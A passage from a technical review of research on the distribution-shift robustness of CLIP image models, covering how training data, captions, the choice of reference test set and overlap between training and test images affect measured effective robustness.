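- **Language supervision.** CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels.
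- **The contrastive loss.** CLIP learned to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.
- **Zero-shot use.** Nobody fitted CLIP to ImageNet before testing it.

Radford and colleagues warned that their comparison did not prove that training on ImageNet causes the usual loss of accuracy, because the large, varied dataset or the captions could also explain CLIP's robustness. They compared CLIP models of different architectures and sizes, and found that neither architecture nor size affected robustness.

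### The same photographs with and without captions

Isolating the effect of language requires training on the same images with captions and with labels. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues built a dataset for this, ImageNet-Captions, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). An earlier release of ImageNet listed the web address of every image, and many of the addresses led to Flickr. They retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written, and kept the images that are also in the standard training set. This gave 463,622 captioned images, about 36% of that set. The text contains the class name for 94% of them.

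They then trained a ResNet-50 on these images in several ways.

| What the model learned from | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Flickr title | 26.2 |
| Title and description | 27.8 |
| Title, description and tags | 31.5 |
| "A photo of a …" with the class name | 50.5 |
| Class labels, as an ordinary classifier | 48.7 |

Longer captions raised accuracy, and plain class names raised it much more. But the models trained on captions stayed close to the line of ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. The best of them scored 24.0% on ImageNetV2, compared with the 23.0% predicted by Andreassen and colleagues' line. That difference is 0.05 on the logit scale, while the difference for OpenAI's CLIP is 0.27.

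Fang and colleagues also gave the model the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. Accuracy rose but effective robustness did not.

The second experiment instead removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset that does produce robust CLIP models. The dataset contains 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. The researchers first trained a vision transformer on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used each match as a label. This labelled 1.7 million images, which they used to train the network further as an ordinary classifier.

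The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, and their effective robustness was similar.

| Training images | Without a language model | With captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Close to the ImageNet line | Close to the ImageNet line |
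| YFCC-15M | Above the line | Above the line |

Changing the training images moved the models off the line, but adding or removing language did not. Fang and colleagues therefore concluded that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Language matters indirectly, because captions let models train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

The YFCC classifier's labels still came from captions, so the experiment shows that robustness doesn't require a language model, but not that the text was unnecessary. All these models are also much less accurate than OpenAI's best CLIP, which has 76% ImageNet accuracy, so applying the result to that model assumes that the trend lines continue that far.

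### The size of the training set

Fang and colleagues ruled out data size as the source of CLIP's robustness by citing experiments that Taori, Miller and their colleagues ran on random subsets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Those experiments used at most 1.28 million images, a tiny fraction of CLIP's training set.

Tu and colleagues later studied larger training sets. They found that CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs from LAION followed the same trend on every factor in ImageNet-X, while models trained on OpenAI's own data followed a different one. ImageNet-X uses ImageNet's own photographs, so this isn't direct evidence about new photographs or drawings, but the result holds across a wide range of training-set sizes. OpenCLIP's developers also reported that their models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer share an effective-robustness trend with OpenAI's models.

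Training set size still matters in practice. The YFCC model has high effective robustness, but its ImageNet accuracy is 37.9%, so it misclassifies most ordinary photographs. Adding data from the same source improves a model's accuracy along its existing line but, in these results, doesn't shift that line upward.

### Prompts, contrastive losses and zero-shot use

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the sentences used for classification make CLIP robust. They tried over a hundred variations of these sentences on a trained model, using one to 80 templates, different class names, no template, or random words around the name. Some variations raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's predictions with random guesses had the same effect.

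To check whether the contrastive loss explains CLIP's robustness, they tested SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn by comparing images with each other. All three were trained on ImageNet and showed little or no effective robustness. These methods don't compare images with text as CLIP does, but the ImageNet-Captions models did, and they weren't robust either.

OpenAI's blog post announcing CLIP suggests that the model is robust because it is used zero-shot. The post compares ImageNet models to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers, and calls this the cheating hypothesis. To test it, OpenAI trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors, using ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve.

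This is good evidence that fitting a model to ImageNet can bring gains that don't carry over, but it doesn't show that zero-shot use makes CLIP robust. The ImageNet-Captions models chose classes by comparing the image with sentences, as zero-shot CLIP does, and had no added robustness. The YFCC classifier was robust even though it had learned a fixed list of classes from labels. The two differ in whether their training images came from ImageNet, so the part of the cheating hypothesis that still holds is a claim about training data. That claim also fits the loss of robustness when CLIP is trained further on ImageNet.

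### Which web images help

If CLIP's robustness comes from the source of its images, the next question is which sources work best. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on data from six sources.

| Source | Pairs (millions) | Origin | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 | Flickr | – |
| LAION | 15 | Web pages | ImageNet-R |
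| Conceptual Captions | 12 | Web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 12 | 350 Reddit forums, mostly photographs | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15 | A stock-image site | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | 5 | Wikipedia | – |

No source was best on every shift, and on ImageNetV2 the models trained on each of the six fell on the same line. Careful curation did not guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia data did not consistently beat sources with very little filtering. The number of drawings in each source may explain part of the pattern.

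Adding a second data source can make a model less robust than training on the better source alone. Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting line fell between the lines for the two sources alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line. When they varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

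They explain this with a simple mathematical model of two classes. Each dataset has a direction along which its classes differ. Write θ for the direction of the training data, θ₁ and θ₂ for those of the ID and OOD tests, and s₁ and s₂ for how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test. On the probit scale, the slope of the line is

slope = s₂ cos(θ₂, θ)/(s₁ cos(θ₁, θ))

The number of training images cancels out, so adding more data from the same source does not change the slope. The slope still depends on the direction of the training data.

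In an invented example, the OOD direction is 60° from the ID direction, and s₁ and s₂ are equal. Source A points the same way as the ID test, and source B points halfway between the two tests, at 30°. An equal mixture of A and B points at 15°.

| Training data | Slope | OOD accuracy at 70% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.50 | 60% |
| Equal mixture | 0.73 | 65% |
| Source B | 1.00 | 70% |

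The model covers only linear classifiers, but real networks behaved in the same way. It also leads to a way to estimate the effect of a data mixture without training on it. Averaging the outputs of two CLIP models, each trained on one source, gives accuracies on the same line as those of a single model trained on the mixture.

Filtering may work better than mixing. LAION's creators kept only image-caption pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored as a good match. In the mathematical model, filtering data with a more robust model always improves the slope. Nobody had yet shown that this explains LAION's results. But a CLIP model trained on LAION learns from pairs selected with an earlier CLIP model, so its robustness isn't fully independent of OpenAI's data.

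### A ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) studies how much data an ordinary classifier needs to match CLIP. The researchers limited the task to 100 ImageNet classes and assembled JANuS, a collection of images with both captions and labels. People had labelled the images from ImageNet and OpenImages, while an automatic search supplied the labels for those from LAION and YFCC.

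The table shows results for ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers. The last column gives their average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, using only the classes these test sets share with the 100 classes.

| Training data | Images (approximate) | ID accuracy (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| With OpenImages added | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
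| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 12 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |

The model trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate under distribution shift as CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Models trained on the captions with CLIP's loss never did better than ordinary classifiers, and did worse when trained on about 480,000 images or more.

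The two rows with 1.2 million images are the most useful for finding the cause. With the same architecture, loss and number of images, training on JANuS gave 4.8 points less ID accuracy than training on ImageNet but 15 points more accuracy under shift. Training on ten times as many images from ImageNet-21K gave much lower accuracy under shift than JANuS. This supports the conclusion by Fang and colleagues in much more accurate models, although JANuS also has about ten times as many images for each of the 100 classes.

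The comparison with CLIP is less fair because the ResNet-50 specialised in the 100 test classes, whereas CLIP had to cover anything on the web. The study also compares average accuracy instead of ρ. It shows that a robust classifier for a limited task doesn't need 400 million pairs, but not whether the same is true for all 1,000 classes. Above 400 million images, Feuer and colleagues found limited signs that captions might help, but had too few comparable models to be sure.

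Feuer and colleagues also dispute that data is almost the only cause. VOLO, a newer transformer design, scored 55% on sketches, compared with 25% for the much older VGG-16, although both were trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. VOLO's higher general accuracy explains some of the difference, but they argue that the gain is larger than that accuracy would suggest.

### Richer captions and uneven classes

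The captions in ImageNet-Captions often describe the images poorly. One picture of a rocking chair has the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a joke about someone's mother. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from ordinary Flickr text, but detailed captions might still help.

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives theoretical reasons to expect this. A model that has to match each lighthouse with its own caption must learn how lighthouses differ, whereas an ordinary classifier can treat them all alike. This pushes the model to use features that vary a lot within the class. Details learned from one class can also help with another. If captions mention snow on lighthouses, the model may learn to separate snow from the object, which would help it with snowy benches. Xue and colleagues support the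 theory with synthetic data and with CLIP models trained on two captioned datasets. In related work cited by Feuer and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues (2022) found that contrastive training with text beats SimCLR when the dataset is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent.

A more recent experiment supports the conclusion of Fang and colleagues. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses no text, from scratch on the same images with matching settings. The two models were comparably robust. CLIP was 9.3 points better at distinguishing between similar classes, so captions can improve recognition without improving robustness.

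CLIP also learns some classes from captions much better than others. Feuer and colleagues removed every YFCC pair whose caption matched an ImageNet class name and trained CLIP on the remaining 10 million pairs. The model still scored 33% on the 100 mixed classes but only 3% on 100 dog breeds. Web data also covers classes unevenly. Among the labels that Fang and colleagues found in YFCC, the most common class had 280,351 images and the rarest had one.

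*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that class imbalance affected CLIP less when the images within each class were more varied. Web images made classes harder to tell apart, but could reduce the effect of imbalance when the model used a pre-trained text encoder. "Robustness" in this paper means learning rare classes well, so these results don't show that varied images raise accuracy on shifted test sets.

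### What the training data leave unexplained

Models trained on up to about 15 million images can have effective robustness without language supervision or the contrastive loss, and training with both on ImageNet's photographs doesn't produce it. Prompts and zero-shot classification aren't enough to produce it either. Training set size alone is an unlikely cause, but above a few million images the evidence comes more from comparing existing models than from controlled experiments. None of the experiments here included an ordinary classifier trained on OpenAI's 400 million images, which remain private, so language supervision could still have a benefit that appears only at that scale.

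Attributing CLIP's robustness to "the data" is also vague, because it doesn't identify which property of the data matters. Fang and colleagues credit a more diverse training distribution, but their experiments changed the whole dataset rather than diversity alone. A mixture of YFCC and LAION is more diverse in the ordinary sense than either source, yet models trained on it are less robust than models trained on the better source alone. Diversity within a source or class may still matter, but the number of sources is a poor measure of diversity.

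Every image in ImageNet-Captions and YFCC-15M comes from Flickr, but only models trained on YFCC-15M are robust, so the source website doesn't explain the robustness either. ImageNet's creators searched for class names and kept the images in which workers recognised the class, and this selection probably explains the difference. A direct test would start with YFCC-15M and apply these steps one at a time, keeping the number of images fixed, to see when the robustness disappears.

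It is also unclear what a robust model learns from the better data. Crabbé and colleagues compared the image vectors of 16 robust CLIP encoders with those of less robust models. In many robust encoders, a few numbers in the vector were far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised numbers. Kurtosis is about 3 for a bell-shaped distribution and much higher when a few values dominate. It was close to 3 in standard models and in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

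These outlier features can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost them but kept some of their robustness. The same study counted the human concepts, such as objects and textures, that each encoder represented. CLIP models represented many, including those trained on ImageNet-Captions, which weren't robust. Training with language seems to add concepts to a model, while the training images seem to determine how far its accuracy is above the ImageNet line. That distance also depends on using ImageNet as the only ID test.

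## Choosing the reference test for models trained on different data

To compute ρ, researchers predict a model's OOD accuracy from its accuracy on a reference test, usually ImageNet. Unlike standard models, CLIP-style models were not trained on images like those in ImageNet, and Shi and colleagues argue that this mismatch exaggerates their robustness. A model does worse on a reference test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted OOD accuracy and raises ρ.

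### How the choice of reference reverses the result

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models' line was above the ImageNet models' line except at very low accuracies. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' earlier finding that YFCC models are more robust.

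With a reference test made of YFCC images in place of ImageNet, the ImageNet models' line was now mostly above the YFCC models' line. Only the horizontal axis had changed, since the models and their accuracies on ImageNetV2 were the same as before.

The same reversal happened on CIFAR-10.2, where the ImageNet models led the CIFAR-10 models when CIFAR-10 was the reference but trailed them when ImageNet was. On ImageNet-R, however, switching to the YFCC reference closed the gap between the YFCC and ImageNet models without putting the ImageNet models ahead.

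### Fitting a plane instead of a line

Shi and colleagues propose using one reference test for each training dataset. Their baseline extends the single-reference formula to two accuracies, x and y:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b)

Ordinary least squares again gives the weights and b. On the logit scale, the baseline is a plane in a three-dimensional plot, with the two reference accuracies on the horizontal axes and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

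In an invented example, w_x and w_y are both 0.5 and b is −0.4. One model was trained on ImageNet and the other on web images, and each does better on the test that matches its training data.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Web test accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | ρ, ImageNet reference | ρ, web reference | ρ, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 70 | 55 | 53.1 | 0 | +15.9 | 0 |
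| Trained on web images | 55 | 70 | 53.1 | +15.9 | 0 | 0 |

The logits of 70% and 55% are 0.847 and 0.201. Half of their sum, minus 0.4, is 0.124, which converts back to 53.1%, so both models lie exactly on the plane.

Each line in the single-reference columns is fitted to models whose training data match the reference. The example assumes that all models of one kind lose the same amount of accuracy on the logit scale when evaluated on the other kind's test. The ImageNet line then predicts 37.2% for a model with 55% ImageNet accuracy, so the web model is 15.9 points above the line. The ImageNet model has the same advantage when the web test is the reference.

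### Labels for the second reference test

YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues labelled images by searching the text for ImageNet class names, much as Fang and colleagues had done to train a classifier. They searched the tags in YFCC-15M and the whole caption in LAION-15M, a random sample of LAION-400M. They kept an image only if its text matched exactly one class. For each class with at least 100 labelled images, they moved 50 from the training data to the test set.

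Class subsampling left 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION. The comparison leaves out more than half of ImageNet's classes, mainly those that captions rarely name. CLIP models often do badly on such classes, so their accuracies would probably be lower if all classes were included.

Nobody checked these labels by hand, and a caption can mention a lighthouse that isn't in the picture. Some of the errors may favour the web-trained models, which were trained on the same kind of captions and may have learned to repeat their errors, as EVA-02 seems to have done with ImageNet's. That would raise these models' accuracy on the web test and lower their ρ.

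### Models used to fit the plane

For the comparison with LAION, the fit used 107 models:

- 37 trained only on ImageNet, including ResNets and vision transformers
- 14 CLIP models with ResNet image encoders, trained only on LAION
- 56 trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION

The comparison with YFCC used 103 models of the same three kinds. Many were trained on only 5% to 50% of a dataset, and the mixtures provided other combinations of the two reference accuracies.

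The web-trained models therefore help to determine the baseline, and the single-reference results below come from a line fitted to the same 107 models.

### Results with two references

The table shows how the results change when the LAION test is used as a reference alongside ImageNet. The OpenCLIP models are off-the-shelf models with ViT-B/32 image encoders. They were trained on LAION-400M and were not used in the fit.

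| Shifted test set | R² of the fit | Average ρ, LAION-15M models (points) | Average ρ, OpenCLIP models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 → 0.999 | +1.42 → −0.03 | +4.70 → +0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 → 0.982 | +9.48 → −0.65 | +39.80 → +7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 → 0.937 | +8.71 → −1.10 | +38.92 → −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 → 0.906 | +4.24 → +1.77 | +6.94 → −1.35 |
| **Average ρ** | – | **+5.96 → 0.00** | **+22.59 → +1.30** |

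The single-reference R² on ImageNet-R is low because one line is fitted to two groups of models with very different accuracies on drawings. Across the four test sets, the single-reference ρ averages −5.05 for the ImageNet models and about 6 for the LAION models, a difference of about 11 points. With both references, that difference is close to zero, and the average ρ for YFCC models falls from 2.59 to 0.77.

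Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. But an average ρ can be near zero because positive and negative values cancel out. The OpenCLIP models are 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R and slightly below it on two other sets. The plane's predictions are off by an average of 2.6 points in absolute value, far less than the 22.6 points with ImageNet alone.

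The remaining 7.5 points could be real robustness or an error in the plane. The LAION models in the fit were trained on at most 15 million pairs, while the OpenCLIP models were trained on about 400 million and use a different architecture. The OpenCLIP models' accuracies may therefore lie outside the range where the plane is reliable.

SLIP models, which combine CLIP's training with SimCLR's, also stay above the plane when trained on YFCC. They average a ρ of +10.6 with one reference test and +3.2 with two. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because SimCLR's altered images may count as a change in the training distribution.

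The choice of reference test also affects conclusions about further training. The LAION models that Shi and colleagues trained further on ImageNet have an average effective robustness of −1.3 when ImageNet is the only reference and +2.0 when both tests are used.

### Why a plane can hide a real gain

An average ρ near zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single plane can closely fit two groups of models that differ greatly. In the three-dimensional plot, the models trained on each dataset lie roughly along a line, and two parallel lines always lie on a common plane, however far apart they are.

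In the invented example, suppose the web model's OOD accuracy is 65% instead of 53.1%, and all the other web models improve by the same amount on the logit scale. A plane with weights of about 0.12 for ImageNet and 0.88 for the web test, and b = −0.15, again gives both groups a ρ of zero, so the web models' ρ has not changed even though they are much better at the shifted test.

The models trained on mixtures are a better test, because they don't have to lie on a plane fitted to the other two groups. When Shi and colleagues left them out of the LAION fit, the average error in predicting their accuracy was 0.5 points on ImageNetV2, 1.6 on ImageNet-R, 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.9 on ObjectNet. The plane therefore predicts their accuracy well. But this doesn't show whether the LAION models are robust, because mixing two datasets also moves the usual measure of robustness smoothly from one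 dataset's value to the other's, as Nguyen and colleagues found.

The problem is most serious for drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) estimates that drawings and other renditions make up 8 to 14% of LAION but only about 1% of ImageNet. The LAION test probably includes many too. A model that has learned to recognise drawings then scores higher on the LAION test, which raises its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R and lowers its ρ. The calculation therefore counts the skill that ImageNet-R is meant to measure as ordinary in-distribution accuracy.

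Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the web test consists of drawings and that two models each get 60% of its photographs right. One recognises 20% of the drawings and the other 60%. Their accuracies on the web test are then 56% and 60%, so a 40-point difference on drawings changes the overall accuracy by only four points. Drawings could therefore account for a large gain on ImageNet-R only if the plane gives the web test a high weight. The fitted weights would show whether it does. A more direct check would be to remove the drawings from the LAION test, refit the plane and see whether the LAION models' ρ on ImageNet-R rises.

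This objection matters much less for ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs. The LAION models' lead over the ImageNet models on ImageNetV2 shrinks from 2.6 points to about zero, and drawings are unlikely to explain the change. The reversal with YFCC also appeared on ImageNetV2. The evidence that the choice of reference test exaggerates CLIP's robustness is therefore stronger for new photographs than for drawings. The results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are consistent with a large gain in accuracy from the training data.

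Both papers attribute the difference between CLIP-style and standard models to their training data. Fang and colleagues count the gain from better data as robustness, while Shi and colleagues subtract any part of that gain that also appears on a test set drawn from that data.

### When the method does not apply

Each reference test has to come from a model's own training data, so the method can't be applied directly to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private. LAION would be a doubtful substitute, because Tu and colleagues found different trends for models trained on LAION and models trained on OpenAI's data. There is therefore no two-reference version of the 5.8-point advantage that Radford and colleagues reported for CLIP on ImageNetV2.

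Shi and colleagues list other limits. Their method relies on the two reference tests being more similar to each other than to the shifted test. They acknowledge that sets such as ImageNet-R may not be fully out-of-distribution for a model trained on web data. The method also needs a clear linear trend among models trained on the same data, so they suggest using it only when the fit is good enough. It could in principle cover three or more datasets, but that would require training many more models.

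Shi and colleagues don't recommend replacing the single reference when all the models share a training set. In that case, the single-reference and two-reference methods can rank models differently. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Among the LAION models, τ was 0.65 on ImageNet-R but −0.49 on ImageNetV2. The negative value may be mostly noise, because these models' two-reference ρ values on ImageNetV2 have a standard deviation of only about half a point.

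### Later work that kept ImageNet as the reference

The two-reference method has not replaced the usual practice of using ImageNet alone. Crabbé and colleagues accept that no group of models stands out when YFCC is added as a reference, but they use only ImageNet because they want to explain the clear differences that appear with that choice. Wang, Jia and colleagues also compare CLIP models with a baseline fitted to standard ImageNet models.

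Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, a separate research group, object that several reference tests require several evaluation runs. They treat ImageNet as a fixed point of comparison, whether or not a model trained on it, and replace accuracy with a measure of how serious a model's mistakes are. Calling an ostrich a flamingo is a smaller mistake than calling it a lion. For a true class y and a wrong answer y′, the distance is

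D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(N)

where N is the narrowest WordNet category that contains both classes and f measures how specific a category is. A model's score is the average distance over its mistakes. The idea is that a model that relies on grass in the background may confuse ostriches with lions, while one that relies on long legs will confuse them with other birds.

Across 36 standard models and 39 trained with language, this score explained 70 to 92% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, while ImageNet accuracy explained 1 to 27%. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet accuracy explained 96% of the variation and the new score explained 34%.

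The score can be computed without knowing the training data, so it also works for OpenAI's CLIP. But it may partly measure the effect of language, since captions could teach a model which classes are related without making it more robust. The models trained on ImageNet-Captions would be a good test because they had no added robustness. If their mistakes are as mild as those of other CLIP models, mild mistakes are not a reliable sign of robustness.

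### Which reference to use

Someone choosing a model for tasks like ImageNet's can use ImageNet as the only reference test, with the baseline fitted to standard models. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model learned to recognise cartoons from cartoons or from photographs.

To find out whether a model generalises beyond its training data, researchers need a reference test for each training dataset and a shifted test that is unlike any of those datasets. Calculating effective robustness (ρ) separately with each reference test is also useful. If the choice of reference test changes which model has the higher ρ, no result from a single reference test supports a claim about generalisation.

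ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch don't meet the second condition for a model trained on LAION, and adding a reference test doesn't fix that. The distortions in LAION-C, designed by Li and colleagues, come closer to meeting it because they are rare in web data. If a model's training data is private, researchers can measure how useful the model is on ImageNet-like tasks, but they can't tell how much of its accuracy comes from generalising beyond that data.

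## Checking whether web-trained models have already seen the test domains

Where a model's training data are public, as with LAION, researchers can search them for images that make a test easier than it looks. The training data may contain the test image itself, a near-duplicate of it, or other images of the same kind. Each case needs a different check. For a pencil sketch of a lighthouse from ImageNet-Sketch, they are:

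| What the training data contain | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The test image | The same file | Match the files, then score the model without the matches |
| A near-duplicate | The same sketch, cropped or resized | Compare image vectors, then score or retrain without the close matches |
| The same kind of image | Any sketch, even of a cat | Sort the training data by style, then retrain without the sketches |

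### Copies and near-duplicates

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images from 35 datasets. For each dataset, they ran a duplicate detector, set its threshold by looking at the closest pairs, and split the test images into an overlapping part and a clean part. They compared CLIP's accuracy on the whole test set with its accuracy on the clean part. The median overlap was 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest gain was 0.6 points.

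The effect is small because few images overlap. If a share s of the test images has copies in the training data, the copies raise the score by

s × (accuracy on the copied images − accuracy on the clean images)

Suppose 2% of the test images also appear in the training data, and a model scores 90% on those images and 70% on the rest. The overlap then raises its overall accuracy by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. The overlapping images may also be easier or harder for other reasons, so the 20-point difference can't be attributed to memorization alone. OpenAI's data are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the search for overlapping images.

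Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, ran a similar search on LAION-400M. They turned every image into a vector with a CLIP image encoder and counted two images as near-duplicates if their vectors were less than 0.05 apart.

| Test set | Test images | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
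|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet (shared classes) | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

ImageNet-Sketch has the largest overlap with LAION, at 3.1%. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, compared with 49% of all sketches. By the formula above, the copies raised the model's score by only about 0.6 points. Standard models have a similar advantage on the reference test, because 2.7% of ImageNet's validation images have near-duplicates in its training set.

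### Removing every image closer than ImageNet's

A sketch that is not a copy could still help if it closely resembles a test image. To measure this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned LAION until its nearest images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's are. For each test image t, they found the most similar ImageNet training image:

s(t) = max over ImageNet images x of cos(t, x)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two image vectors. They then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t exceeded s(t). If the closest ImageNet picture to the lighthouse sketch has a similarity of 0.6 (an invented value), they would delete every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6.

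They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with its many duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's own training images. They pruned this collection for each test set separately and for all six together, then trained a new CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on each pruned dataset.

| Test set | Images removed for this set | Accuracy before pruning (%) | After pruning for this set (%) | After pruning for all six (%) |
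|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 377,340 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 44.1 |

Pruning for all six sets removed 12.4 million images, about 6% of the collection. It lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.0 on ImageNet-R, and had little or no effect on the photographs. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch alone, the model still scored 44.8% on the sketches, while the line for ImageNet models predicts about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The model's ρ was therefore still about +31 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

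That conclusion holds for the closest matches, but the pruning equalised only the distance to the nearest image, not the number of images nearby. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of the maximum allowed, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

Another of their experiments suggests this wider neighbourhood matters. They kept the 100 million images of LAION-200M that were closest to the six test sets, and a model trained on them averaged 50.7% on those sets, the same as a model trained on all 200 million. A model trained on a subset of the same size, chosen without using the test sets, averaged 43.7%.

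### Removing every drawing

Deleting one sketch from the training data leaves sketches of other subjects in it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2024) therefore removes drawings and other renditions altogether.

They first used texture to define what counts as a rendition. A picture that keeps fine texture is natural, even if blurry or watermarked, and one with flat or simplified texture is a rendition. Pictures that mix the two, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, went into a third, ambiguous class. One annotator labelled 19,000 LAION images. Two others later relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote agreed with the original label on 93%.

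They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set the thresholds so that, on a validation set, 98% of the images assigned to a class belonged to it. These strict thresholds discarded most of LAION-200M, leaving 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). At 98% precision, about a million images in LAION-Natural would not be natural, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect of removing renditions.

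They then trained CLIP models of the same size on 57 million images from different sources. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The "photographs" are five test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The "renditions" are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from DomainNet, a collection of pictures of the same objects in six styles. For the last two columns, they also used the classifiers to remove images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

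| Training data | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned sets | Renditions, cleaned sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random images from LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Swapping in renditions restored the lost accuracy. The ratio between the first and last rows stayed about the same when the training sets were reduced to 4 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger training sets.

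The cleaning matters because the test sets also mix domains. In samples of 1,000 images, ImageNet-R had 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous ones, while ImageNet-Sketch had 49 natural and 14 ambiguous. A model trained only on photographs can get many of these right, which raises its score on the original test sets.

On both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, ρ depended strongly on the training mixture. Models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the line for ImageNet models than models trained on LAION-Rendition were. But removing the renditions barely changed ρ on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

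Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". The evidence supports this for drawings, where most of the gain depends on drawings in the training data, but not for new photographs. The question is hard to settle for photographs with the same experiment, because the "domain" of ObjectNet or ImageNet-A would have to be defined well enough to remove it from the training data. This is the reason given in the 2023 paper for not attempting the experiment.

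Removing the drawings also changes how often the model sees each class, because some objects appear more often in drawings than in photographs. The comparison does not control for this, but the steady accuracy on photographs suggests that it had little effect overall.

### Unseen styles and unseen combinations

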